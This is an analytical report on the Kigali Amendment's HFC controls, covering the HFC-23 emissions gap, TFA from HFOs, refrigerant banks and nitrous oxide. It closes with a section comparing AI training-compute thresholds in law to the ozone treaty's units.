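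| Year | Consumption (tonnes) | Emissions (tonnes) | Bank at end of year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 62 | 416 |
| 2026 | 86 | 72 | 479 |
| 2029 | 74 | 73 | 492 |
| 2037 | 49 | 62 | 416 |

Emissions keep rising for about six years after consumption has peaked, because more gas still goes into equipment each year than leaks out. They return to their 2023 level only in 2037, by which time consumption has halved. The delay would be shorter for equipment that leaks faster, such as a supermarket system with long pipes, and longer for foam, which can hold its gas for decades. A country can also shorten the delay by recovering gas from old equipment, though the limits on supply do not require it to.

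A rise in HFC emissions for some years after 2023 would therefore be normal. UNEP's latest annual review of greenhouse gases found that emissions of fluorinated gases still increased in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026*. Fluorinated gases also include non-HFCs, such as the sulphur hexafluoride in electrical switchgear, so the increase does not prove that HFC emissions rose.

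The final version of the Secretariat's note keeps the draft's figure for total HFC emissions in 2020, which is about 80 per cent higher than the 2019 total that Velders and colleagues inferred from air samples. Emissions could not have grown that much in a year, so the two figures must come from different methods, and the one based on air samples is the safer estimate of what reached the atmosphere. The 2026 scientific assessment should provide a newer total. Its executive summary is out and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

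### Avoided warming, and how much of it is due to Kigali

Every estimate of avoided warming compares the amendment with an imagined world, and the published figures use different ones:

| Source | What the estimate compares | Warming avoided by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Velders and colleagues, 2022 | National policies with no controls at all | 0.13–0.14°C |
| Velders and colleagues, 2022 | Kigali and national policies with national policies alone | 0.10–0.27°C |
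| Velders and colleagues, 2022 | Kigali and national policies with no controls at all | 0.24–0.40°C |
| Ozone Secretariat, 2026 | Kigali with a world without the amendment | Up to 0.5°C |
| Ozone Secretariat, 2026 | Kigali and more efficient cooling with neither | Up to 1°C |

The ranges from Velders and colleagues are differences between their projections, calculated by subtracting low from low and high from high. They project that HFCs would add at most 0.44°C by 2100 even if governments did nothing, so no treaty could avoid 0.5°C of warming by limiting HFCs. The last figure, which the Secretariat's head, Meg Seki, gave to the November meeting, also counts emissions from power stations, because more efficient air conditioners need less electricity. That benefit is large, but the amendment encourages efficiency without requiring it.

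The Secretariat's emissions figures are hard to reconcile. It projects that without the amendment emissions would rise from 1.45 billion tonnes of CO2e in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050, and that the amendment will avoid more than 80 billion tonnes by then. If emissions rose in a straight line, they would total about 86 billion tonnes. Avoiding 80 billion would leave 6 billion over thirty years, or 0.2 billion a year, a quarter of what Velders and colleagues estimated for 2019. If emissions with the amendment instead stayed at around 0.9 billion tonnes a year, close to what Velders and colleagues project for 2050, the amendment would avoid about 59 billion. The 80 billion may come from an older projection with higher emissions.

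In the 2022 projections, the Kigali Amendment accounts for 42 to 68 per cent of the warming avoided by all HFC controls, and national policies account for the rest. Kigali's share is larger in the scenarios where demand for cooling grows fastest, because most of that growth would happen in developing countries, few of which had strict rules of their own.

The effects of domestic rules and the treaty are hard to separate because the two support each other. The European Union's 2014 limits on HFCs came before the amendment and gave manufacturers a market for substitutes, which made it easier for other countries to accept a treaty. The US law of 2020 came after the amendment and copied its CO2-equivalent weights. If Congress passed that law partly because of Kigali, counting it only as a national policy understates what the amendment achieved.

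Up to 2026, though, national and regional rules have probably done more than the amendment. HFC emissions in 2017 to 2019 were already about 20 per cent below the 2015 forecast, before the treaty's first limit could have had much effect. Group 1's limits have so far required few countries to reduce anything. In Europe, the EU's own regulation is stricter than the treaty. It aims to end the supply of HFCs by 2050, while the treaty stops at 15 per cent of the baseline. Everitt (2026), in *European HFC phase-out remains on track*, reports that lawful supply in 2025 was 2 per cent below the EU regulation's maximum. European companies would presumably have cut their HFC use by about as much without the amendment. The amendment adds most in the 2030s and 2040s, when developing countries have to make cuts that no other rule requires.

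### Why HFC-23 needed its own rule

Most HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product, so it does not fit a system that limits supply. A factory makes HCFC-22 by replacing two of the three chlorine atoms in chloroform with fluorine. In a small share of the molecules, the reaction also replaces the third, which produces HFC-23. The factory can sell a little of this gas for uses such as fire suppression, but must burn, store or release the rest.

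The phase-out of HCFCs will not end the production of HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. Factories also use HCFC-22 as a raw material for fluoropolymers, the plastics in non-stick pans and cable insulation. The treaty does not count gas used up in this way, so HCFC-22 production for that purpose can continue indefinitely.

The negotiators therefore controlled the emissions directly. Article 2J, in the text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, requires each party that makes HCFCs or HFCs to ensure that its plants destroy their HFC-23 emissions "to the extent practicable", using technologies that the parties have approved. The duty began in 2020, with no later start date for developing countries.

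The HFC-23 rule sets no numerical limit. A country that exceeds its HFC limit by one tonne of CO2e has broken the treaty, but governments can dispute what "practicable" means, including what a plant can afford and how often its incinerator may be out of service. They must report each plant's HFC-23 emissions, but reporting how much HFC-23 the plants generate is voluntary. Without the amount generated, nobody can work out what share a plant destroys.

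Reported figures suggest the rule is working well. According to TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), plants generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 and emitted 1,003, which means they captured or destroyed about 96 per cent. The figures for 2023 were similar, at 24,376 and 959 tonnes. TEAP considers the data for both years complete, unlike those for 2019 to 2022, when some producing countries had not yet ratified.

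### How scientists infer emissions from the air

Scientists can check the reported total because HFC-23 stays in the atmosphere for more than two centuries. Winds mix it around the globe long before it breaks down, so a modest number of stations in clean air can track the world average. From that average, scientists calculate emissions with a simple balance:

**emissions in a year = increase in the amount in the atmosphere + amount that broke down during the year**

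Suppose, in round numbers close to the real ones, that the air contains 36 parts per trillion of HFC-23 and that this rises by one part per trillion in a year. One part per trillion of HFC-23 across the whole atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes. The 36 parts therefore weigh about 446,000 tonnes, of which roughly 2,000 break down in a year. Emissions for the year would be the increase plus the amount that broke down, or about 14,400 tonnes.

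This emissions estimate does not rely on factory reports, and it depends very little on the gas's exact lifetime. If the breakdown estimate were wrong by a fifth, the emissions figure would change by only 400 tonnes. The larger uncertainties come from calibrating the instruments and from estimating the whole atmosphere's content from measurements at a few places.

Scientists cannot tell from a world average where HFC-23 came from, so they need stations downwind of industrial regions. When the concentration at one of these stations jumps, they use weather records to trace the path of the air and estimate which region released the gas. Many regions have no suitable station.

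### The gap

By this method, emissions of HFC-23 peaked at 17,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019, fell, and were about 14,000 tonnes in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, TEAP reports. The uncertainty is 1,000 tonnes either way. TEAP took these figures from the 2026 scientific assessment and compared them with every source that it could identify:

| Source of HFC-23 emissions | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
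| By-product emissions that governments reported for 2024 | 1,003 |
| Other known industrial sources and uses | 500–2,500 |
| – of which making fluoropolymer ingredients from HCFC-22 | 100–1,000 |
| – of which making other fluorine chemicals | 70 |
| – of which impurities in HCFC-22 leaking from equipment | 27 |
| – of which using HFC-23 as a raw material | 26 |
| **Total from known sources, rounded** | **1,500–3,500** |
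| **Total inferred from the air** | **13,000–15,000** |

In November 2025, the treaty's panels estimated unexplained HFC-23 emissions at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. At the treaty's GWP of 14,800, that is 142 to 197 million tonnes of CO2e, or 18 to 25 per cent of the 0.8 billion tonnes of HFC emissions that Velders and colleagues estimated for 2019.

The meeting record gives no year for the gap, but it probably describes 2023. An earlier estimate used air measurements up to 2022, according to the *SAP Report on HFC 23* by the Scientific Assessment Panel, the treaty's atmospheric scientists. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) then presented a longer record in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel Response to Decision XXXVI/3*. The exact year makes little difference because measured emissions were level from 2022 to 2024. The 2026 figures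 give almost the same gap, 9,500 to 13,500 tonnes.

Some official accounts of HFC emissions include very little HFC-23. In its July draft, the Ozone Secretariat attributed 0.03 per cent of HFC emissions in 2020 to by-product HFC-23, a share it took from a model by Purohit and colleagues. That share of the draft's total, 1.45 billion tonnes of CO2e, is equivalent to 29 tonnes of HFC-23, less than a thirtieth of what governments report.

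### Possible explanations

Measurement error cannot explain the whole gap. Even if emissions were at the bottom of the measured range and every other known source were at the top of its range, more than 9,000 tonnes would still be unexplained.

Some HFC-23 forms in the atmosphere. Certain HFCs, HFOs and related gases break down into trifluoroacetaldehyde, and sunlight can turn part of that into HFC-23. TEAP reports that the Scientific Assessment Panel estimates these reactions produce less than about 200 tonnes a year. EFCTC, whose members sell HFOs, argues that HFOs and their chlorinated relatives produced less than 17 tonnes in 2022. The dispute matters for judging HFOs, whose sales are growing, but even 200 tonnes is about 2 per cent of the unexplained HFC-23.

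Reported and measured emissions began to diverge widely in 2015. A new industrial process could in principle be responsible, but according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, TEAP told the parties in 2025 that it had found no new industry or source that could account for the divergence.

That leaves the plants known to generate the gas, or similar plants that nobody reports. If the known plants were responsible for all the HFC-23 that other sources cannot explain, they would be releasing about half of what they generate, rather than the 4 per cent that governments report. If unreported plants were responsible and destroyed nothing, they would have to generate about half as much HFC-23 as all the reported plants together. Hidden production on that scale seems less likely than poor destruction at known sites, because an HCFC-22 factory is large and sells to many customers, which makes it much harder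 to hide than a switched-off incinerator. Both could also be happening at once.

Plants have a financial reason not to destroy HFC-23, because incineration costs money and yields nothing to sell. For some years the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon market under the Kyoto Protocol, paid factories in developing countries to destroy it. The market for HFC-23 credits ended in 2015, the year the divergence began. TEAP pointed out the coincidence to the parties but stressed that any link was speculative. It is reasonable to suspect one, because plants were no longer paid to run the incinerators and the treaty did not require destruction until 2020. But the timing alone does not show whether any plants stopped destroying the gas, or which ones.

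HFC-23 emissions fell from 17,000 to 14,000 tonnes around the time the new rule took effect, so the rule may have helped. But if every plant had performed as its government reported, measured emissions should have dropped to 3,500 tonnes or less. Instead, they have stayed level since 2022.

### What the parties decided

The parties have asked their panels about HFC-23 every year since 2022. In November 2025 Canada, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland proposed another update. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that some delegates questioned the purpose of repeating the same request, while others stressed the size of the discrepancy. The parties agreed to the update. According to UNEP, they also invited countries with HCFC-22 plants, on a voluntary basis, to explain how they estimate emissions and to report how much HFC-23 their plants generated, captured, destroyed and stored in 2025.

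The resulting report describes how China, the European Union, India and the United States estimate their emissions, but its section on annual verification covers only China and the European Union. Verification matters because an estimate usually starts from the plant's own records. If an incinerator was out of service for a month and the outage is missing from the log, the estimate will count the escaped gas as destroyed.

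The parties met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026 with new figures from the panels and the same gap as the year before. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they adopted a decision that encourages countries to share emissions data derived from air measurements and any analysis of where HFC-23 comes from, and that requests further work from the Scientific Assessment Panel. Sharing is again voluntary, and the Secretariat's account mentions no inspections and no definition of "practicable". The decision is still more useful than another request for reporting methods, because regional measurements don't depend on what factories report.

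Gaps in monitoring are a separate problem. Scientists advising the treaty have identified ten regions and locations where new stations would fill them, and the Secretariat has been assessing five priority ones, according to its August 2026 note. The parties had allowed it to spend 100,000 dollars on this work in 2026, and the Multilateral Fund had set up a source of funding for stations. In Kigali the parties discussed who would govern the stations, pay for them, share the data and bear liability. They adopted no decision on monitoring because they could not agree on matters such as the arrangements for host countries.

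## Harms that CO2 equivalents do not count

A limit in CO2e is useful as long as a lower total means less harm, but in four cases it may not. A machine with a low-GWP refrigerant can waste electricity. A refrigerant with almost no GWP can leave a lasting pollutant in water. Gas that a country counted years ago can still be leaking. And nitrous oxide, which depletes ozone, is in none of the treaty's annexes. Only the water pollutant repeats the HFC problem exactly, because neither of the treaty's units can measure it. The units could measure the other three harms, but the treaty's accounts leave them out.

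### Electricity

An air conditioner warms the climate through the gas it leaks and through the power stations that supply it, and the treaty counts only the gas. Suppose that a household's air conditioner loses one kilogram of R-410A over twelve years, including whatever escapes when it is scrapped. It uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, from a grid that emits 0.6 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. The table compares it with three possible replacements that lose the same amount of gas:

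| Machine | Refrigerant (kg of CO2e) | Electricity (kg of CO2) | Lifetime total (kg of CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-410A | 2,088 | 7,200 | 9,288 |
| HFC-32, same electricity use | 675 | 7,200 | 7,875 |
| HFC-32, 20% more electricity | 675 | 8,640 | 9,315 |
| HFC-32, 20% less electricity | 675 | 5,760 | 6,435 |

The three HFC-32 machines count the same under the treaty, but one does slightly more damage than the machine it replaces. This result depends on how much CO2 the power stations emit. If they emitted less than about 0.17 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the gas in the R-410A machine would do more damage than generating its electricity.

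For the world as a whole, the electricity used for cooling matters more than the refrigerants. Refrigerants caused 36 per cent of the emissions from cooling in 2022, according to a UNEP model that the Ozone Secretariat cites. In this model, complying with the Kigali Amendment would by itself cut emissions in 2050 by 1.1 billion tonnes of CO2e, and the accompanying efficiency gains would cut them by another 2.2 billion. The first figure is near the bottom of the range implied by the 2022 projections of Velders and colleagues, 1.0 to 2.6 billion tonnes. The efficiency gains would therefore triple the cut. The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) cites a more cautious estimate by UNEP and the International Energy Agency that better efficiency roughly doubles the climate benefit.

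Low-GWP gases do not inherently waste energy, but a manufacturer that changes refrigerant often has to redesign the machine, and may then fit a more efficient compressor or a cheaper one. The parties recognised this in 2016 and adopted two decisions alongside the amendment, though neither set an efficiency standard. Decision XXVIII/2 asked the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee for guidance on the costs of maintaining or improving efficiency when factories change refrigerants. Decision XXVIII/3 asked TEAP to review opportunities to save energy in refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps.

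Most of the money came years later. In December 2022 the Fund set aside 20 million US dollars, mainly to help governments write efficiency standards and train people to apply them. In May 2024 it added 100 million for manufacturers. In December 2024 it added another 40 million for loans to buyers of efficient equipment, who repay them over eight years so that the money can be lent again. By July 2026 the Executive Committee had approved projects worth about 86 million of the 160 million.

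National governments do most of the regulating. According to the Ozone Secretariat, 149 countries have efficiency rules for room air conditioners, but only 47 sets of rules also limit the refrigerant's GWP. The actual gap is smaller, because a country can control efficiency under one law and HFC imports under another. A more serious problem is that efficiency standards apply to only about half of the electricity that air conditioners use in Africa, compared with about 89 per cent worldwide.

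Manufacturers can sell air conditioners in Africa that they could not sell at home. A 2020 study found widespread dumping of inefficient air conditioners with obsolete refrigerants in ten African markets, according to *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*, a report by Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC. The treaty's accounts are of little help because the importing country's account includes neither the gas inside the air conditioners nor the electricity they use. The country's HFC level rises only later, when technicians import gas to refill them.

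### A lasting pollutant from HFOs

HFOs add nothing to a country's HFC level, and they warm the climate very little because they break down fast. However, their breakdown products can last much longer.

HFO-1234yf, the usual replacement for HFC-134a in new cars, lasts only about two weeks in the air. Hydroxyl radicals, which remove many pollutants from the atmosphere, break it apart at its double bond. One of the fragments, trifluoroacetyl fluoride, reacts with water in clouds to form trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain carries to the ground. Its salts dissolve in rivers and lakes and hardly break down there.

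Nearly all HFO-1234yf ends up as trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). The two molecules have almost the same mass, so a tonne of the gas produces about a tonne of the acid. At most about a fifth of HFC-134a molecules produce TFA, and they do so over more than a decade. HFO-1234ze mostly breaks down by a different route and produces much less TFA than HFO-1234yf.

If carmakers replace 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a with the same amount of HFO-1234yf, their country's HFC level falls by 1.43 million tonnes of CO2e. The amount of TFA that eventually forms from the refrigerant rises from at most about 220 tonnes to about 1,000. Measured in the treaty's CO2e, the switch is a complete success, just as the switch from CFC-12 to HFC-134a was when measured in ODP-tonnes.

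Whether the extra TFA does any harm is disputed, and the question has become part of a larger dispute about per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a family of thousands of fluorinated chemicals often called "forever chemicals". Under the broadest definitions, a single fully fluorinated carbon atom makes a substance a PFAS, so HFO-1234yf, HFC-134a and TFA qualify but HFC-32 does not. *MOP 37 Highlights* (Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues, 2025) reports a presentation by the treaty's Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, according to which nearly a third of the gases that the treaty controls can be classed as PFAS.

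TEAP objects to judging the gases by the PFAS label. In November 2025 it told the parties that people had wrongly attributed to refrigerants and their breakdown products the properties of PFOA and PFOS, two PFAS that are toxic and build up in living things. TEAP acknowledged that TFA salts persist in surface water, but argued that persistence does not make every PFAS the same kind of toxin.

That is a good argument against condemning TFA by association, but it does not show that TFA is safe. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) reports that TEAP was still considering the evidence on its toxicity in July 2026. TFA's persistence also matters regardless of any likeness to PFOA. If almost nothing removes TFA from a lake with no outlet, the concentration keeps rising for as long as rain brings more. It may rise from a harmless level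 to a harmful one, and a later ban would not remove the TFA already there. But if TFA is toxic only at concentrations far above any that HFOs could produce, its persistence would do little damage. To settle the matter, scientists need to know how much TFA future HFO use will add to water and what that amount does to people and wildlife.

At the parties' meeting in November 2026, fourteen civil society organisations named PFAS pollution linked to refrigerants among the threats to the treaty's achievements. KBC reports that researchers have found PFAS in the water, sediment and plants of the Nairobi River. But PFAS come from many products, including firefighting foam and waterproof clothing, so their presence in the environment alone does not show how much came from refrigerants.

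Regulators began to respond before there was full agreement. In November 2025 the European Union told the other parties that some of the treaty's original assumptions, including those on PFAS, needed reassessment. In July 2026 it said it would make a proposal on PFAS, possibly with exemptions for critical uses that lack alternatives. TEAP wants jurisdictions to align their rules and take account of the properties of individual chemicals. According to Sollberger and colleagues, it warned the parties that uncertainty about PFAS rules could slow the phase-down of HFCs. Meanwhile, HFO producers have expanded their capacity to supply foam makers.

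This uncertainty already affects aviation. Aircraft engines and cargo holds still depend on halon-1301 to put out fires. Designs now in production will need it for at least another fifty years, although TEAP's fire experts expect supplies to run out in about 2035. One possible replacement, 2-BTP, might count as a PFAS under broad definitions, and the industry won't commit to it without confidence that it will remain usable for 12 to 25 years. The possibility of a PFAS rule can therefore prolong the use of halon-1301, which destroys ozone.

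Some equipment can avoid both HFCs and HFOs by using propane, isobutane, ammonia or CO2. These refrigerants contain no fluorine, so they cannot form TFA, and their GWPs are very low. Isobutane is already the main low-GWP choice in household refrigerators, and ammonia in large industrial systems. But propane and isobutane are flammable, ammonia is toxic, and CO2 works at high pressure. TEAP's refrigeration experts told the parties in July 2026 that no refrigerant is ideal, since buyers also have to weigh safety, performance, cost and the availability of trained technicians.

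### Gas already in equipment

CO2e is a good measure of the gas inside existing machines, but the treaty counts supply rather than leaks, so its count is the same whether an owner recovers the gas or releases it.

The world's bank of ozone-depleting gases and HFCs held 7.68 million tonnes in 2022, according to a study that the Ozone Secretariat cites. If it all escaped, it would equal 13.4 billion tonnes of CO2e, almost seventeen times the annual HFC emissions that Velders and colleagues estimated for 2019. The ozone-depleting part of the bank is shrinking, but the HFC part should grow until about 2030. The treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel reports that in 2024 HFC emissions already contributed more to warming than emissions of all the ozone-depleting gases combined.

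Technicians can keep gas out of the air by preventing leaks, recovering it for reuse, or sending it for destruction. Preventing leaks seems especially important in Viet Nam. Equipment there held about 49,072 tonnes of HCFCs and HFCs in 2024, equal to 85.2 million tonnes of CO2e, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). Discarded machines accounted for only 560 tonnes that year, about 1 per cent of the total. If the rest leaked at even 5 per cent a year, leaks would release more than four times as much gas as the discarded machines contained.

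Fewer leaks would also reduce consumption, because so much new gas is used to refill existing machines. In developing countries other than China, servicing refrigeration equipment accounted for 94 per cent of HCFC consumption in 2024 (EIA, 2025). The Ozone Secretariat estimates that better maintenance could avoid about 39 billion tonnes of CO2e between 2025 and 2050. That is nearly three times the warming effect of the entire bank in 2022, because the estimate includes electricity savings as well as refrigerant.

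The treaty gives some credit for recovery and destruction, since its formula for production leaves out recycled gas and subtracts destroyed gas. A country can therefore service equipment with recycled gas without coming closer to its limit. But a country at its limit can use the credit for destruction to produce the same amount of new gas, so destroying old gas reduces total emissions only if the country leaves the credit unused. Many developing countries are now well below their limits, so destroying gas there would probably reduce total emissions.

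Tighter limits should make recovery more profitable by raising the price of new gas. The European Union had cut HFC consumption by 72 per cent from its baseline by 2024, and companies there reclaimed 2,086 tonnes of HFCs that year, as much as the EU's factories made. Scarcity has helped, but reclaimed gas was still only about 5 per cent of the EU's total HFC supply.

Japan relies more on compulsion. Since a 2019 legal change, managers of commercial equipment have faced direct penalties if they fail to recover the gas at disposal, and scrap dealers have needed a certificate of collection before accepting a machine. In 2023 operators recovered 4,163 tonnes from about 1.49 million machines, an average of 2.8 kilograms each. Recovery is harder to organise where small, informal workshops service household units. Many of these workshops lack even basic recovery equipment.

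Many developing countries also have nowhere to send recovered gas. Earlier destruction projects paid for by the Fund fell short of their targets because transport was expensive, facilities were scarce and there was too little gas to keep them running. Some countries classify used refrigerant as hazardous waste, so exporting it for destruction can require lengthy procedures under the Basel Convention, the treaty on shipments of such waste. Ghana is developing its own kiln. Viet Nam has tried a smaller steam-based system and passed a law in November 2026 to promote the collection and recycling of controlled gases.

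The parties have mostly responded with studies and plans. In 2023 they asked TEAP to assess leak prevention and the treatment of used refrigerants. In 2025 they ordered a study of the quantities of used and unwanted gas, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports had accumulated significantly in developing countries. The Fund has given 127 countries a total of 12 million dollars, an average of under 95,000 dollars each, to make inventories and plan for collection and disposal. These grants are enough to locate the gas, but not to build an industry to collect and dispose of it. The Executive Committee is due to consider a separate fund for refrigerant management in June 2027.

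### Nitrous oxide

Unlike HFCs, nitrous oxide destroys ozone, so its harm could be measured in the treaty's original unit, but no annex lists it. The gas rises to the stratosphere, where part of it turns into nitric oxide, which catalyzes ozone destruction much as chlorine does. Scientists have estimated its ozone depletion potential (ODP) at about 0.017, a little under a third of HCFC-22's. The gas also warms the climate, and the climate treaties already cover it.

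In July 2026 Lesotho proposed that the parties ask TEAP and the Scientific Assessment Panel for information on the gas, which it called the last uncontrolled ozone-depleting substance. That was an overstatement, because some very short-lived chlorine compounds also harm ozone and have no limits under the treaty. Although Lesotho asked only for an assessment, not controls, it withdrew the proposal so that it could consult other African countries, and said it hoped to present it again.

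The discussion showed that controls on nitrous oxide would be difficult to negotiate. Bahrain, supported by Saudi Arabia, Qatar and four other countries, argued that parties already had enough work under the Kigali Amendment, that many developing economies depend on agriculture, and that other conventions were better suited to the problem. Switzerland replied that nitrous oxide also has industrial uses, which could fall within the treaty's scope. Switzerland, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Africa welcomed further discussion.

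According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Russia denied any connection between nitrous oxide and atmospheric ozone, and said a European air pollution treaty already covered the gas. The first claim contradicts the chemistry. In the second, Russia seems to have confused nitrous oxide with the nitrogen oxides in exhaust fumes.

Bahrain's objection is stronger, because limits on supply would not work for most nitrous oxide. Microbes in the soil make it from nitrogen in fertiliser and manure, and the amount varies with the soil, the weather and how farmers apply the nitrogen. Farmers do not buy or import this gas, so there are no sales or shipments to limit. Industrial emissions are easier to control. Factories that make nitric acid or ingredients for nylon produce nitrous oxide as a by-product, and their operators can destroy it on site. The parties could require this destruction, much as they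 did for HFC-23, without limiting farmers.

### Whether the treaty needs a third unit

The parties have responded to these problems with money, reports and guidance. They have not adopted a third unit, which would not help with most of the harms. Electricity emissions can already be measured in CO2e, but a limit on a machine's total lifetime emissions would require assumptions about how many hours its owner will run it and how clean the grid will be in ten years. A customs officer can check the gas in a cylinder but cannot check those assumptions. National efficiency standards avoid the problem by testing each model under the same conditions.

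TFA is the one harm that would need its own measure. A party could calculate it simply by multiplying its tonnes of each gas by a weight, the tonnes of TFA that one tonne of the gas produces. The weight would be close to 1 for HFO-1234yf and zero for HFC-32 and propane. A particular ceiling would be harder to justify, since scientists have not agreed on how much TFA is too much.

National and regional PFAS laws are a better place than the Montreal Protocol for any limit on sources of TFA, because a chemicals regulator can consider all the sources together. These include certain pesticides and medicines, which a refrigerant treaty could not limit. There is still a case for acting through the Protocol, since its limits on HFCs now help to create demand for HFOs. Micronesia argued in 2012 that the parties should deal with the effects of their own limits, and that argument applies here too. If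 the limit is set under PFAS laws, the parties' experts would need to advise regulators on uses such as aviation, where a ban could prolong the use of halons.

This division of work is reasonable only if other laws exist and someone pays for the work the treaty leaves voluntary. In 2025 the parties argued over whether estimates of the Multilateral Fund's needs should include efficiency and old gas in equipment, which EIA calls "non-compliance requirements" because no country has to act on them to meet its limits. They agreed that the estimates would cover all the parties' decisions but use a method based on compliance. The 695 million dollars agreed for 2027 to 2029 is 41 to 57 per cent of TEAP's revised estimate, which allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) gives as 1.230 to 1.692 billion. When money is short, the Executive Committee will presumably pay first for what the treaty requires, leaving less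 for efficiency and recovery.

The parties could also do more about TFA without limiting it. Requiring countries to report their HFOs would help against smuggling, as EIA has argued. It would also let the treaty's panels calculate how much TFA the move away from HFCs will produce, which regulators need to know whichever side is right about the hazard.

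## Training compute as a measure of AI risk, and where the two have separated

Training compute has much the same role in AI law as ODP-tonnes had in the ozone treaty. Regulators can measure it before any harm occurs, and for more than a decade models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. Since late 2024, however, developers have increasingly improved models in ways that add little or nothing to training compute.

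### Counting the operations

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts its data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses Nvidia's A100 chip to illustrate how this total differs from a chip's speed. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so in a week it can perform up to 1.9 × 10²⁰.

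For language models, a rule of thumb gives the total from two figures:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data**

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and its pre-training data came to about 15 trillion tokens:

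**6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

This agrees with the figure of about 3 × 10²⁴ in *How to update if pre-training is dead*, an online discussion of trends in AI training. Ten thousand A100s at full speed would need about 12 days. A real run takes longer, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. Developers then improve the model with further training, and rules differ on whether to count it. The EU AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples) and the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the computation and many other companies also fine-tune the same model. There is no agreed standard, according to *The Role of Compute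 Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI.

### Why lawmakers chose it

A compute threshold sets an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique by two corporate lawyers, describe the main examples:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks |
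| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (in force since January 2026) | 10²⁶ | Safety and transparency duties |
| New York's RAISE Act (as signed in December 2025) | 10²⁶ and over $100 million in computing costs | Safety and reporting duties |

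*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that proposals for an international treaty mostly set lower thresholds, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. By the estimate above, DeepSeek-R1-0528's training compute is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones, not counting any later training.

Heim and Koessler break the reasoning behind thresholds into a chain:

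**training compute → prediction error → capability → potential harm**

Researchers have measured the first step most thoroughly, using scaling laws that describe how a model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. Lower error usually brings greater capability, though sometimes in jumps. Versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores rose sharply. A more capable model can do more harm because it can help with more dangerous tasks and more people rely on it.

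Each step is only a correlation, and the errors accumulate. To illustrate, if all three correlations were 0.9 and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and harm would be about 0.73. This is why Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

Compute also has practical advantages. A developer must plan a large training run in advance, so it can tell a regulator before the run starts roughly how much compute it will use. The companies that rent out the chips can check that figure without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10²⁶-operation run at about $70 million, assuming a low chip rental price, so a threshold at that level spares universities and most small firms.

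### The same capability from less compute

The first question is whether a given amount of compute keeps producing the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the paper uses models tested on several benchmarks to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65.

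They then related capability to training compute:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

*k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family used a single training recipe, which kept *b* constant within the family. The average *k* was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. Compute is therefore a good guide to capability when the recipe is fixed.

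But recipes improve, and among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate is rough because *k* comes from only twelve models, and the annual factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50 depending on the family.

Other estimates differ widely:

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed for a given capability | Time to fall tenfold |
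|---|---|---|
| Three lower estimates | 3–4 times | 20–25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI author's best guess | 10 times | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months |

The first row comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which collects figures from separate sources. The third comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Its author gives an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50, and suspects that much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms.

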